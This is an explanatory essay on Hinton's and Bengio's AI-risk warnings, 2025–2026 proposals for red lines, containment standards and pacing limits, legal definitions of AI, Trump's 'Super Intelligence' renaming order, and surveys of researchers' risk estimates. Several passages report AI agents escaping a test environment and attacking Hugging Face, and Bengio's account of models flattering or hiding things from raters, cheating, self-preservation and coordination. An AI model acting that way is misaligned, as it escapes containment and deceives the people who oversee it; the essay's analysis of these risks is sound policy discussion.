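Li's objection is hard to answer, because good mothers overrule their children all the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had used a toddler as their example of someone who should not be given an off switch. Hinton told The Atlantic that a machine much more intelligent than people would often take control away from them, because "that's the way to get stuff done". Under his proposal people might be safe without being in charge, but they would depend on the machine being right about what is good for them, as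 the people in *With Folded Hands* did.

### Red lines and a ban

In September 2025, Hinton and Bengio also joined about 200 experts and former politicians in asking governments to agree on international "red lines" by the end of 2026. These would prohibit the most dangerous uses of AI and the most dangerous behaviour by AI, such as copying itself without human intervention. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* reports that the group demanded no specific steps but suggested that countries draft the rules, scientists publish standards for checking them, and governments eventually negotiate a binding treaty.

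The Future of Life Institute published a more drastic statement on 22 October 2025. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met:

1. There is broad scientific consensus that people can develop it safely and controllably.
2. There is strong public support for doing so.

Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Andrew Yao signed. Other signatories included Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, the businessman Richard Branson, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Tens of thousands of people added their names later, according to the essay *In Support of a Moratorium on Superintelligence*, which describes the proposal as a pause. That word may be too mild, since this prohibition has no end date, while the 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause.

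The second condition is fairly easy to measure. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the institute published with the statement, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. The first condition is harder to measure. LeCun already thinks people can keep advanced machines under control, while Hinton doubts it, and the statement doesn't specify how many doubters would prevent a consensus.

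Violations of the ban would also be hard to recognize. The institute described superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A company could reach that level one skill at a time, starting with mathematics and programming, and each step might look like an ordinary improvement. A government would need to forbid some earlier step to prevent the last one, and the statement contains no guidance on which.

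### After the attack on Hugging Face

In May 2026, Bengio argued that AI was developing too fast with too little independent oversight, as The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* reports. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of the test and attacked the company Hugging Face. In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, an essay for Time magazine, Bengio (2026) called this and similar incidents "a real-world preview" of losing control of AI.

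Two days after the Time essay, Bengio posted *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* on his website. The post offered an explanation based on how companies train their models. A model first learns to imitate text that people wrote in pursuit of their own goals, so it also picks up patterns of goal-seeking. Companies then reward it for correct answers to checkable problems, for completing tasks with software tools, and for behaviour that human raters approve of.

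Each kind of training can go wrong. Raters tend to prefer text that agrees with them, so a model can score well by flattering them. It can also score well by hiding things from them. A model may also learn to preserve itself, for the reason Omohundro gave in 2008. Agents with overlapping goals have a reason to cooperate. Bengio expects such behaviour to become more serious as models improve, because a better model finds better ways to reach a goal, including ways its makers would object to.

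He presented these ideas as hypotheses. They fit OpenAI's finding that its training had reinforced cheating, but they also support LawZero's case for a different kind of training, so independent researchers need to test them.

On 15 September Bengio told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI, and he called for treaties and institutions like those for nuclear weapons. He described the destruction of humanity as an extreme case, but said an attack that shut down a banking system would still be "very, very serious". The nuclear comparison is useful mainly because it shows that rival countries have agreed on limits before. Limits on AI would be harder to verify, because inspectors can count missiles and measure uranium, but a trained model is a file that someone can copy.

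### Hinton's steering wheel

The next day Hinton briefed US senators privately, and told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. He wanted independent evaluators to test AI models, and compared this to the Food and Drug Administration's checks on medicines. A drug company has to show that a drug is safe before selling it, whereas AI companies mostly release a model first and deal with problems as they appear. Hinton said that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes.

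He returned to the idea in a podcast on 6 October, saying that perhaps one or two years were left, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview. He also described using a GPT model to work on an algorithm he had thought of thirty years earlier. In a few minutes the model designed an experiment, ran it and reported the result, which would once have taken him a week. He still had to choose the problem and decide what the result meant. The experience helps to explain both his urgency and his view that AI research will not stop.

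A rule modelled on the FDA's would have one large gap, because it would apply only when a company wants to release a model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing and, unlike an untested drug, could act outside the laboratory without anyone releasing them.

Some experts therefore wanted the companies monitored as well as their products. More than 100 of them, including Hinton, signed a public letter calling for more independent oversight of the leading AI companies, Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported on 19 September in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*.

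### The letter of 13 October

About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell, called for controls on the testing of AI that can carry out cyberattacks in an open letter on 13 October 2026. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (Reuters, 2026) reports that they wanted companies to keep such models off external networks at first and to accept independent oversight. They also wanted an international body to set standards for containment, the measures that keep a model inside its test environment.

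The proposed international body would keep a register of containment failures. CNN Chile's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo* explains that the register is needed because researchers can't learn from mistakes they never hear about. Companies would report each failure to the body, which would later make it public. Hinton and Bengio had also asked for an international body in 2024, but its purpose was to make sure that countries registered their powerful models.

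David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who helped draft the letter, said the scientists had talked to people in both AI and computer security (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). The letter reads more like a security standard than a warning about superintelligence. The signatories considered the recent failures irresponsible by ordinary cybersecurity standards and thought better isolation could have prevented them. They wrote that without immediate changes, later incidents would be "far more damaging".

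LeCun did not sign the letter, although he had blamed the July attack on badly designed test environments, which is much the same diagnosis. Someone who thinks extinction is science fiction could support every demand in the letter. The most likely objection is the practical one that an agent that has never used the internet is hard to test for work on the internet, so companies would want to know how long "at first" lasts.

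### "Better off never developing it"

On the day the letter came out, The Guardian published an interview in which Hinton answered Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Huang had said in September that all of Hinton's predictions were wrong and that his figure of 10% to 20% for the risk of extinction was "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that nobody would get on a bus if told it had a 10% chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). That is a good reason to take precautions if the figure is roughly right, but it doesn't address Huang's complaint that nothing supports the figure.

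Hinton was gloomier in November. "It might be that we would have been better off never developing it," he said of AI in an interview reported by TechRadar on 4 November. He worried about attacks that would shut down financial systems or cause power cuts, and about AI widening the gap between rich and poor until society was "torn apart". He thought governments might not regulate AI properly until after a serious incident, but that there was still time. In 2023 he had said he did not regret his own work. The November remark is about the whole technology, and the word "might" is important because he also expects AI to bring great benefits in medicine.

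Later that month he told Kennedy that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity, and that people were putting far too little effort into learning to share the planet with a superintelligent machine. He was glad that Anthropic warned of the dangers, but its argument that it should carry on in case China gets there first did not convince him. He preferred to slow everyone down, although he had used a similar argument about China when he refused to sign the pause letter in 2023. His wish to slow AI down also fits awkwardly with his steering wheel metaphor, though someone could want both to slow AI and to steer it. Bengio gave a similar warning on 24 November, telling CBS News that the race was heading towards "huge dangers".

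### Company leaders ask for limits

By then many people building the most advanced systems were voicing similar fears. In July 2026, 1,178 people working in AI, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an open letter about "automated AI development", in which AI systems design their successors. Good thought this process would lead to an intelligence explosion. The signatories warned that it could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They included Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind, who had worked on the off-switch game with Russell.

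They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace of this work. According to *模型失控引发监管讨论升级，超千名从业者联名签署公开信* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report, they wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They wanted to be able to pause later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. "They don't want a pause," Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune (2026).

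The heads of the companies also made proposals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted an independent agency, like the US aviation regulator, with the power to test advanced models and block their release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested an organisation to which companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a requirement. Sam Altman of OpenAI said it might be time to slow down so that society could adapt. By late September Anthropic was calling for a slowdown in the development of the most advanced models, and OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX had backed the call.

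Three years after its own pause letter, the Future of Life Institute noted in its newsletter that OpenAI and Anthropic had both suggested a pause might be needed. But a company that agrees to slow down if everyone else does doesn't have to do anything until someone organises a joint slowdown. In September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a safety accord at the White House. It was voluntary and had no formal enforcement, and the scientists who signed the October letter thought such commitments were not enough.

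On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the more specific proposal that AI laboratories agree on a limit to how far their systems may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going beyond the limit, and a new limit would then apply. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

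Such a limit needs a measurement, and they suggested one from Pachocki called perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives the next word in a passage a probability of 50%, and the word after that 12.5%. Its perplexity is the inverse of the square root of 0.5 × 0.125, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so the laboratories might agree not to go below a set score on a particular collection of text.

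Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but thought the measure missed much of what makes a model capable. Practice at completing tasks, for example, can make a model a much better agent without making it better at predicting text. He also thought laboratories could easily game the measure, staying within the limit by training a model to do slightly worse on the chosen text.

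Kaplan's last objection was that the limit would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, since they could still improve their models that way. Bengio blames this kind of training for much of the misbehaviour of 2026, so a limit on perplexity alone might encourage the training he wants to change. Kaplan and Pachocki had both signed the July letter asking for tools to set the pace. Four months later they agreed that such tools were needed but disagreed on how to measure what they wanted to limit.

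| Demand | Addressed to | What it asks for | What would count as compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Red lines", September 2025 | Governments | International bans on the most dangerous uses and behaviour | Governments agree on the bans by the end of 2026 |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Nobody by name | A prohibition on developing superintelligence | Nobody develops it before scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
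| AI workers' letter, July 2026 | US government | Tools for setting the pace of automated AI development | The tools exist, even if nobody uses them |
| Amodei, July 2026 | US government | An agency that tests models | No company releases a model that the agency has blocked |
| Hinton, September 2026 | US Congress | Approval like that for medicines | Companies show independent evaluators that a model is safe before releasing it |
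| Scientists' letter, October 2026 | Companies and governments | Containment standards and an international body | Companies isolate models that can hack, and report every containment failure |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | AI laboratories | Agreed limits on ability | No laboratory passes a limit before showing that its safeguards are adequate |

The scientists' demand for isolation is the easiest to check, because an inspector can find out whether a computer is connected to the internet. An unreported failure is harder to find. Where a demand depends on a model being "safe" or a safeguard being "adequate", someone has to decide what those words mean, and Bostrom's treacherous turn is a reason to doubt that testing alone could show whether a model or safeguard meets the standard.

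### How governments responded

Governments outside the United States were more willing to discuss such demands than to adopt them. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said on 16 September that she would invite the largest AI laboratories to talks on pacing development. But in October Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, told Reuters that the EU's existing AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, suggested an international "technology stability board" to regulate testing and release and to collect incident reports. Nichols points out that this proposal is close to what the scientists wanted.

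Most of the leading companies are American, so much depended on President Donald Trump. In September he ordered US agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". On 14 September, RTL Today reported, he dismissed warnings about AI's risks as "hoaxes". His administration then softened its position slightly. On 11 October it lifted its block on American laboratories giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety testing. In early November, Reuters reported, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.

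His tone changed more than his policy. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". That position would rule out Hinton's approval process and Amodei's agency. It would still allow voluntary agreements such as the September accord, and perhaps the limits that Altman and Brockman proposed eleven days later, which need no new law.

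## Legal definitions, critics of the name and the 2026 order to say "Super Intelligence"

An approval process like Hinton's, or an agency like Amodei's, would need a law that specifies which programs it covers. McCarthy described the problem as getting a machine to do things that people would call intelligent if a person did them. That description is too vague for such a law, because people disagree about what takes intelligence. Congress still used similar language in a defence act passed in 2018. One of the act's five alternative definitions of artificial intelligence was a system "designed to think or act like a human".

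### Three definitions and a spreadsheet

The definition that matters most in US law today dates from 1 January 2021 and makes no comparison with people. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401* reproduces the text, which defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, for "human-defined objectives". Such systems perceive their environments, turn what they perceive into models by automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options. Congress took most of this from a 2019 text by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The definition was part of a defence act that Trump vetoed, partly because the act would rename some military bases, and Congress overrode the veto.

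The OECD revised its definition in November 2023. An AI system now "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, and the outputs include "content", which covers programs like ChatGPT. Its objectives may be "explicit or implicit", and people no longer need to have defined them. This last change suits neural networks better. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing an aim that nobody had set them. The US wording still covers these agents, since people had given them a test to pass, but it describes them less well.

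The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses nearly the same words as the OECD's revised text. Both texts also mention that systems can vary in autonomy and may adapt once in use. The act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people.

A spreadsheet forecast shows how broad these definitions are. Suppose the owner of an ice-cream shop sold 100, 120, 130 and 150 tubs in the last four months and wants to know how many to order for the next. She could write a formula that adds 10% to last month's sales, or she could have the spreadsheet find the straight line that best fits all four figures, which rises by 16 tubs a month. Both methods give 165.

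| Definition | Last month plus 10% | Best-fitting line |
|---|---|---|
| US statute | Probably not AI, because the program builds no model | AI, if read literally |
| OECD, 2023 | Not AI, because the owner wrote the whole rule | AI, if read literally |
| EU AI Act | Not AI, for the same reason | AI, if read literally, but official guidelines exclude it |

The program calculated the 16 from the sales figures, so it inferred a simple model from data, and its forecast influences how much ice cream the owner buys. In guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission excluded basic methods of this kind, including linear regression, while conceding that they can infer. Excluding them because they are simple is sensible, but the definition contains no test of simplicity, and the guidelines do not bind the courts.

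Such a broad definition does little harm if a law's duties depend on something else, but it would matter much more in a law that banned or licensed everything the definition covered. The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to particular uses, such as hiring, and to the most capable general models. The US statute mainly set up research programmes and committees, so there has been little reason to ask whether it covers a forecast of ice-cream sales.

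### The case against "artificial intelligence"

Roger Needham complained in 1973 that the name covered a very mixed bunch of activities. In their book *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna similarly consider "AI" a marketing term that does not refer to any coherent set of technologies. They want people to name the task that a program automates. An announcement that AI will assess benefit claims gives people little to discuss, but if an official says that a program will guess which claims are fraudulent by comparing them with past cases, someone may ask whether the past decisions were fair.

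They also think the word "intelligence" invites people to imagine a mind. To counter this, the Italian technologist Stefano Quintarelli proposed in 2019 that the programs be called SALAMI, short for "systematic approaches to learning algorithms and machine inferences".

The complaint that AI isn't one thing was stronger in Needham's day. A single large model can now transcribe speech, rank job applicants and draw pictures, so these are no longer always separate technologies. But the legal definitions support Bender and Hanna, because a term that covers both such a model and a line fitted to four sales figures conveys very little.

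Michael Jordan, the machine-learning researcher, objects that the name directs attention to imitating people. He explained why in a 2018 essay with a story about his wife's pregnancy. An ultrasound showed white spots around the baby's heart, and a geneticist said the chance of Down syndrome had therefore risen to 1 in 20. A further test could settle the matter, but it had about a 1 in 300 chance of killing the baby. Jordan found that the figures came from a British study done about ten years earlier with a lower-resolution machine. He suspected the newer scanner was showing noise as white spots. The geneticist then remembered that diagnoses had gone up when the new machine arrived.

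The couple declined the test and had a healthy daughter. Jordan thought that many other parents were getting the same bad advice. If 3,000 women took the test because of such noise, about ten would lose a baby for no reason. The people involved needed a system that tracked where data came from and whether it still applied. A machine that thought like a person would not have helped, since these people were already intelligent. Jordan thinks that this kind of engineering deserves its own name and discipline, and that talk of "AI" hides the need for it.

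### The case for keeping it

Herbert Simon never much liked the name "artificial intelligence" and had preferred "complex information processing". But in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) he decided that the name was here to stay, and that it might be "easier to cleanse the phrase than to dispense with it". He noted that "simulation", his group's other favourite word, had the same problem, because dictionaries also define it as pretence.

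"Artificial" can mean fake, as in artificial flowers, or real but made by people, as in artificial light. The philosopher John Haugeland suggested "synthetic intelligence" in 1985 to make the second meaning clear, as with synthetic diamonds, but few people adopted it.

The vagueness that annoys critics has also been useful. Because the name doesn't specify a method, people kept using it when the field moved from symbolic AI to neural networks, while "expert systems" went out of fashion with the programs it described. Seventy years of papers, laws and contracts now use the name, so a reader can follow the argument from McCarthy to Bengio under one name. This convenience doesn't answer Jordan's criticism, but it means a new name should be much clearer than the old one to be worth the trouble.

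### "Superintelligence" becomes a brand

Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" and Vinge of "superhuman intelligence". Nick Bostrom used "superintelligence" in a 1998 paper, sixteen years before his book of that name. He defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, "including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills". A program that beats everyone at chess and mathematics but can't judge character does not meet this definition.

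For some years, the people who used the word "superintelligence" were mostly those who worried about such machines. OpenAI still used it that way in July 2023, when it set up a team to work out how to control superintelligence and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. The team's leaders, including Ilya Sutskever, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. A month later, Sutskever helped found a company called Safe Superintelligence.

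Larger companies then gave the term a friendlier meaning. Meta created Meta Superintelligence Labs in mid-2025, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised everyone a "personal superintelligence" that would help them reach their goals and be better friends. Microsoft announced a "humanist superintelligence" team that November. It also spoke of "medical superintelligence", meaning outstanding ability in one field, which is a contradiction in terms under Bostrom's definition.

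Meta uses "superintelligence" for something it hopes to give its customers, but it also still uses the word in its older sense, for something that might take over from them. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes a recent warning by Alexandr Wang, the company's chief AI officer, who finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are in every field.

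### The order of 29 September 2026

Trump's orders had used the term "artificial intelligence" until then. His January 2025 order to promote the industry defined "AI" as the 2021 statute does, according to the Federal Register (2025). As late as 2 June 2026, he signed an order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

Trump announced the change at the United Nations on 22 September. Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, reports that he also promised to encourage the technology rather than restrain it. He objected to the word "artificial", telling the assembly, "It's not fake. It's actually amazing," as quoted by Schwartz (2026), in *'Artificial' or 'super'?*. Simon had tried in 1969 to stop people from reading "artificial" as "fake".

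Trump then let his followers on Truth Social, his social network, choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that "super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. Voters had no option to keep the existing name. The order cites no other consultation. The copy that Trump posted also carried the signatures of six technology leaders, including Jensen Huang, Greg Brockman and Dario Amodei, whose company was by then calling for a slowdown.

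The order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, directs executive agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other public communications, as far as the law allows. It does not change statutes or existing regulations, contracts and grants. It also does not apply to Congress, the courts, the states or private companies, which can still say "AI".

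Trump gave two main reasons for the new name. One was that American technologies now "far exceed what was envisioned" when the old name came into use. The other, in the accompanying fact sheet, was that "artificial intelligence" implies tools that merely copy human thinking.

The first reason is hard to reconcile with the Dartmouth proposal, in which McCarthy and his colleagues conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. No system can go far beyond that, and Turing had already told radio listeners in 1951 that machines would outstrip people. Today's models have achieved much of this vision and do better than any person in some fields, so they are a success for artificial intelligence as its founders understood it. The claim is fairer if it refers to what people in 1955 expected to build soon.

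The second reason has some basis, because the proposal referred to simulating intelligence. But McCarthy's definition did not limit machines to copying, so it includes a program that finds a proof nobody had thought of.

A bigger mismatch is between Trump's reasons and his definition. His reasons are about "today's frontier systems", meaning the most advanced ones, but he defined "Super Intelligence" as whatever the 2021 statute calls artificial intelligence. The term therefore includes spam filters, the 1980s program XCON and, on a literal reading, the ice-cream forecast. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that the order changes the terminology but not the range of technologies that federal law covers.

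Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a proper legal definition and any changes to existing statutes. Any new definition would need an act of Congress. It is not clear whether Kratsios delivered anything, and on 6 December Giella was still giving the borrowed definition. Kratsios had outlined his general approach to the UN Security Council on 23 September, when he spoke of the benefits of "SI" and opposed new international bodies that might hold it back.

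### California, Congress and the agencies

The next day, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order for state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence", whatever "rebranded or different terminology" the federal government uses. California has many AI companies and its own AI laws, so a firm there may have to use different names for the same program when dealing with the state and federal governments.

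In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey expects this to be the main practical difficulty. A company might have to list its "SI" on a federal form while its contract with a supplier covers "AI". Today the two terms should cover the same programs if the contract follows the 2021 statute. If Congress later defined "SI" more narrowly, they would no longer match, and someone would have to check the programs one by one.

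On 1 December, Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, guaranteed that from the following year Congress would not use "SI" for artificial intelligence, except for a leading model that is close to "the high bar of super intelligence" or has reached it. As one member, he can only forecast what Congress will do, but it has no duty to follow an order addressed to agencies.

Giella found that most officials have complied, though not consistently. The State Department calls Pax Silica, an agreement about supply chains, a flagship effort on "Super Intelligence", then uses "AI" four times further down the same page. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects it listed from one of its offices have "AI" in their names. Some of this is probably unavoidable, since the scientists had already named their projects and changing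 the words could break an acronym like MAESTRO.

The White House has gone further than the order requires by applying the new name to old policies on its website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. In July 2025 Trump signed an order to promote exports of the "American AI Technology Stack", meaning everything from chips to software. The site now calls it "The American SI Stack", which could mislead historians about when Trump began using the new name.

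Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". Giella reports that on 4 December Trump said the technology might sometimes be "too super" and called for a little care, but defended the new name as "much more accurate". His call for care is close to the concern scientists express when they use "superintelligence" in its older sense.

### One word for a spam filter and a takeover

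The day after Trump's UN speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence, as Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports. They wanted prison sentences of up to 20 years for anyone who broke the ban. By the end of September, then, two nearly identical names were in use for different things, because the executive branch was calling ordinary software "Super Intelligence".

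| Term | Who uses it | What it covers | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Super Intelligence" | US executive branch | Everything the 2021 statute calls AI | Yes, and it has for decades |
| Superintelligence | Bostrom and other researchers | An intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field | No |
| Superintelligence | Signatories of the October 2025 statement | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
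| "Artificial Superintelligence" | Sanders and Casar | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity | Arguably |

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, gives the last definition. It is much easier to meet than Bostrom's, since a machine only has to match people, and only across a broad range of tasks. That is closer to what most researchers call AGI. Some models on sale in 2026 might already qualify, so people on this side of the argument had also come to use "superintelligence" loosely.

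The confusion may not matter much in court, because a well-drafted law defines its own terms. It matters more in everyday conversation. The White House runs a "Presidential SI Challenge" for schoolchildren. A parent who has heard of it, and then hears that Hinton and Bengio want to prohibit superintelligence, could reasonably think that the two scientists are afraid of software that helps with homework. Someone who takes the scientists seriously could instead think that the machine they fear is already in classrooms. Polls would also be harder to interpret. The 64% of Americans who wanted no superhuman AI until it is proven safe were asked about a hypothetical machine, but people asked the same question about "Super Intelligence" could now think it refers to software they already use, such as email.

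"Super Intelligence" and "superintelligence" differ in print only by capital letters and a space, and they sound the same aloud. Even careful writers drop both. Giella's article describes the order as requiring "superintelligence", in one word, as does the summary at the top of Dickey's article.

Lieu's rule would keep the distinction by reserving the grander name for systems that come near the higher standard. Someone would still have to decide when a model is close enough, and the laboratories do not yet agree on how to measure that.

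## How much weight a pioneer's warning carries

Journalists who report a warning from Hinton or Bengio nearly always add that he helped to invent modern AI. This is a reason to listen, but LeCun helped to invent it too, and he is not worried about extinction. How much weight Hinton's warning carries therefore depends partly on whether most AI researchers share his fears, and on how much inventing a method teaches someone about its dangers.

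### What researchers at large think

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

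The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high numbers. For example, five researchers who answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55% would produce the same mean and median. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts how headlines in January 2024 announced that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That figure was only the middle answer in a wide spread. Most respondents also thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

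The wording of the questions affected the answers. Some respondents were asked about extinction caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. The dates varied far more. The median respondent expected an even chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. For automating every occupation, the date was 2116, although an occupation is just a set of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the answer to the question about tasks had been 2060 a year earlier.

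Critics suspected that people worried about AI had been more willing to take part. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that her team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and paid people to respond. About 15% did. Those who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than people also gave a median of 5%, so campaigners can't have produced the figure. But many of the answers came from people who had hardly considered the matter.

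In other settings, the results can depend heavily on who answers. In the 2026 study, the audience at a public event at Harvard, who had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject, answered an adapted version of Grace's question. Their median answer before the event was about 50%.

Experts' forecasts can also be misreported. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute presented 23% as its expert panel's probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The question had asked panellists what share of the panel would later say that rapid progress had happened. The institute corrected the wording after readers complained, according to *Introducing LEAP*.

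### Asking what worries them most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking researchers for probabilities at all, because this treats them as able to see the future. They instead asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers and got 4,260 usable responses, 3,718 of which included an answer to this question.

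Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Karanam notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that slightly more worried about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human values than about existential risk. Adding this group and the 1% who named human disempowerment brings the total to at most about 8%.

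The low response rate is a problem here too. O'Donovan and colleagues put it at 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%, counting only usable responses. The respondents also answered before AI agents had broken into any companies.

The 3% and the 5% don't contradict each other. A homeowner asked to name her biggest worry might mention the leaking roof, yet still think there is a 5% chance of a serious fire and buy insurance. The open question shows what is on researchers' minds, but not how likely they think a catastrophe is. Hinton still isn't typical by either measure. His estimate of 10% to 20% is above the median in Grace's survey, and he talks about extinction far more than most researchers do.

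More recent research suggests that concern about at least some dangers has grown. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in 2025, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research among the most severe risks. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. That result is about policy, so it isn't directly comparable with Grace's 5%. A researcher may want a slowdown to protect jobs while thinking extinction unlikely, or may think a 5% risk is high enough to justify one.

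In 1972, about half of those who answered Michie's question on machine takeover called the risk negligible. Concern about takeover has long been a respectable minority view, and the view that somebody should do something about it may no longer be a minority one.

### Why experts disagree

Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) looked for the cause of the disagreement by surveying 111 AI experts. Those who knew least about AI safety ideas were also the least concerned. Only 21% of all the respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Omohundro's chess robot.

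This could mean that the arguments persuade people who learn them, or that people who are already worried are more likely to read them. Neither explanation fits Bengio's history well, since he had understood Russell's arguments for years before he changed his mind.

Experts also disagree about how fast AI will improve. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. OpenAI's agents solved one of these problems, Navier-Stokes, in September 2026, more than thirteen years before the deadline. This doesn't show that 30% was a bad estimate, since things with a 30% chance often happen. But an expert who was that doubtful should probably be less confident now about what AI will not do.

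### What building a system teaches

A warning about loss of control combines four claims: machines will become more capable than people within a certain time, they may pursue harmful aims, people may be unable to stop them, and companies and governments will not prevent this. A pioneer knows most about the first two. Hinton and Bengio can explain why nobody can look up a goal in a neural network, while an economist or a senator would have to take their word for it.

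They have no such advantage on the last claim. When I. J. Good became more pessimistic in 1998, his reason was international competition, a subject on which a statistician has no more expertise than a diplomat. Even on the first claim, the field's founders have a poor record, as Simon's and Minsky's forecasts show. Anyone who defers to the pioneers' warnings because of their technical knowledge must also account for LeCun, who has the same knowledge but disagrees. The disagreement must then depend partly on something else, such as whether the first serious accident will leave people able to learn from it.

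Another argument for listening to Hinton is that he is criticising his own life's work. In *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, Alpañés (2026) writes that Hinton now regrets that work to some extent. Courts often trust a statement more if it harms the person who makes it, and an example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a listener puts the chance of serious danger at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. A campaigner who has always warned about technology would warn 95% of the time if the danger were real and 90% if it weren't, so his warning raises the listener's estimate only to about 5.3%. An inventor who hates to criticise his own work might warn 30% of the time if the danger were real and 5% if it weren't. His warning multiplies the odds by six, which raises the estimate to 24%.

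The second calculation gives Hinton's warning too much weight. He was already gloomy in 2015, so he was less reluctant than the imaginary inventor, and by 2023 he was 75 and no longer needed Google. Saying that an invention could end the world also implies that it is extremely important. LeCun's reassurance also counts as evidence. Since Hinton and Bengio rely on many of the same arguments, their warnings together are weaker evidence than warnings from two people who had reached their conclusions separately.

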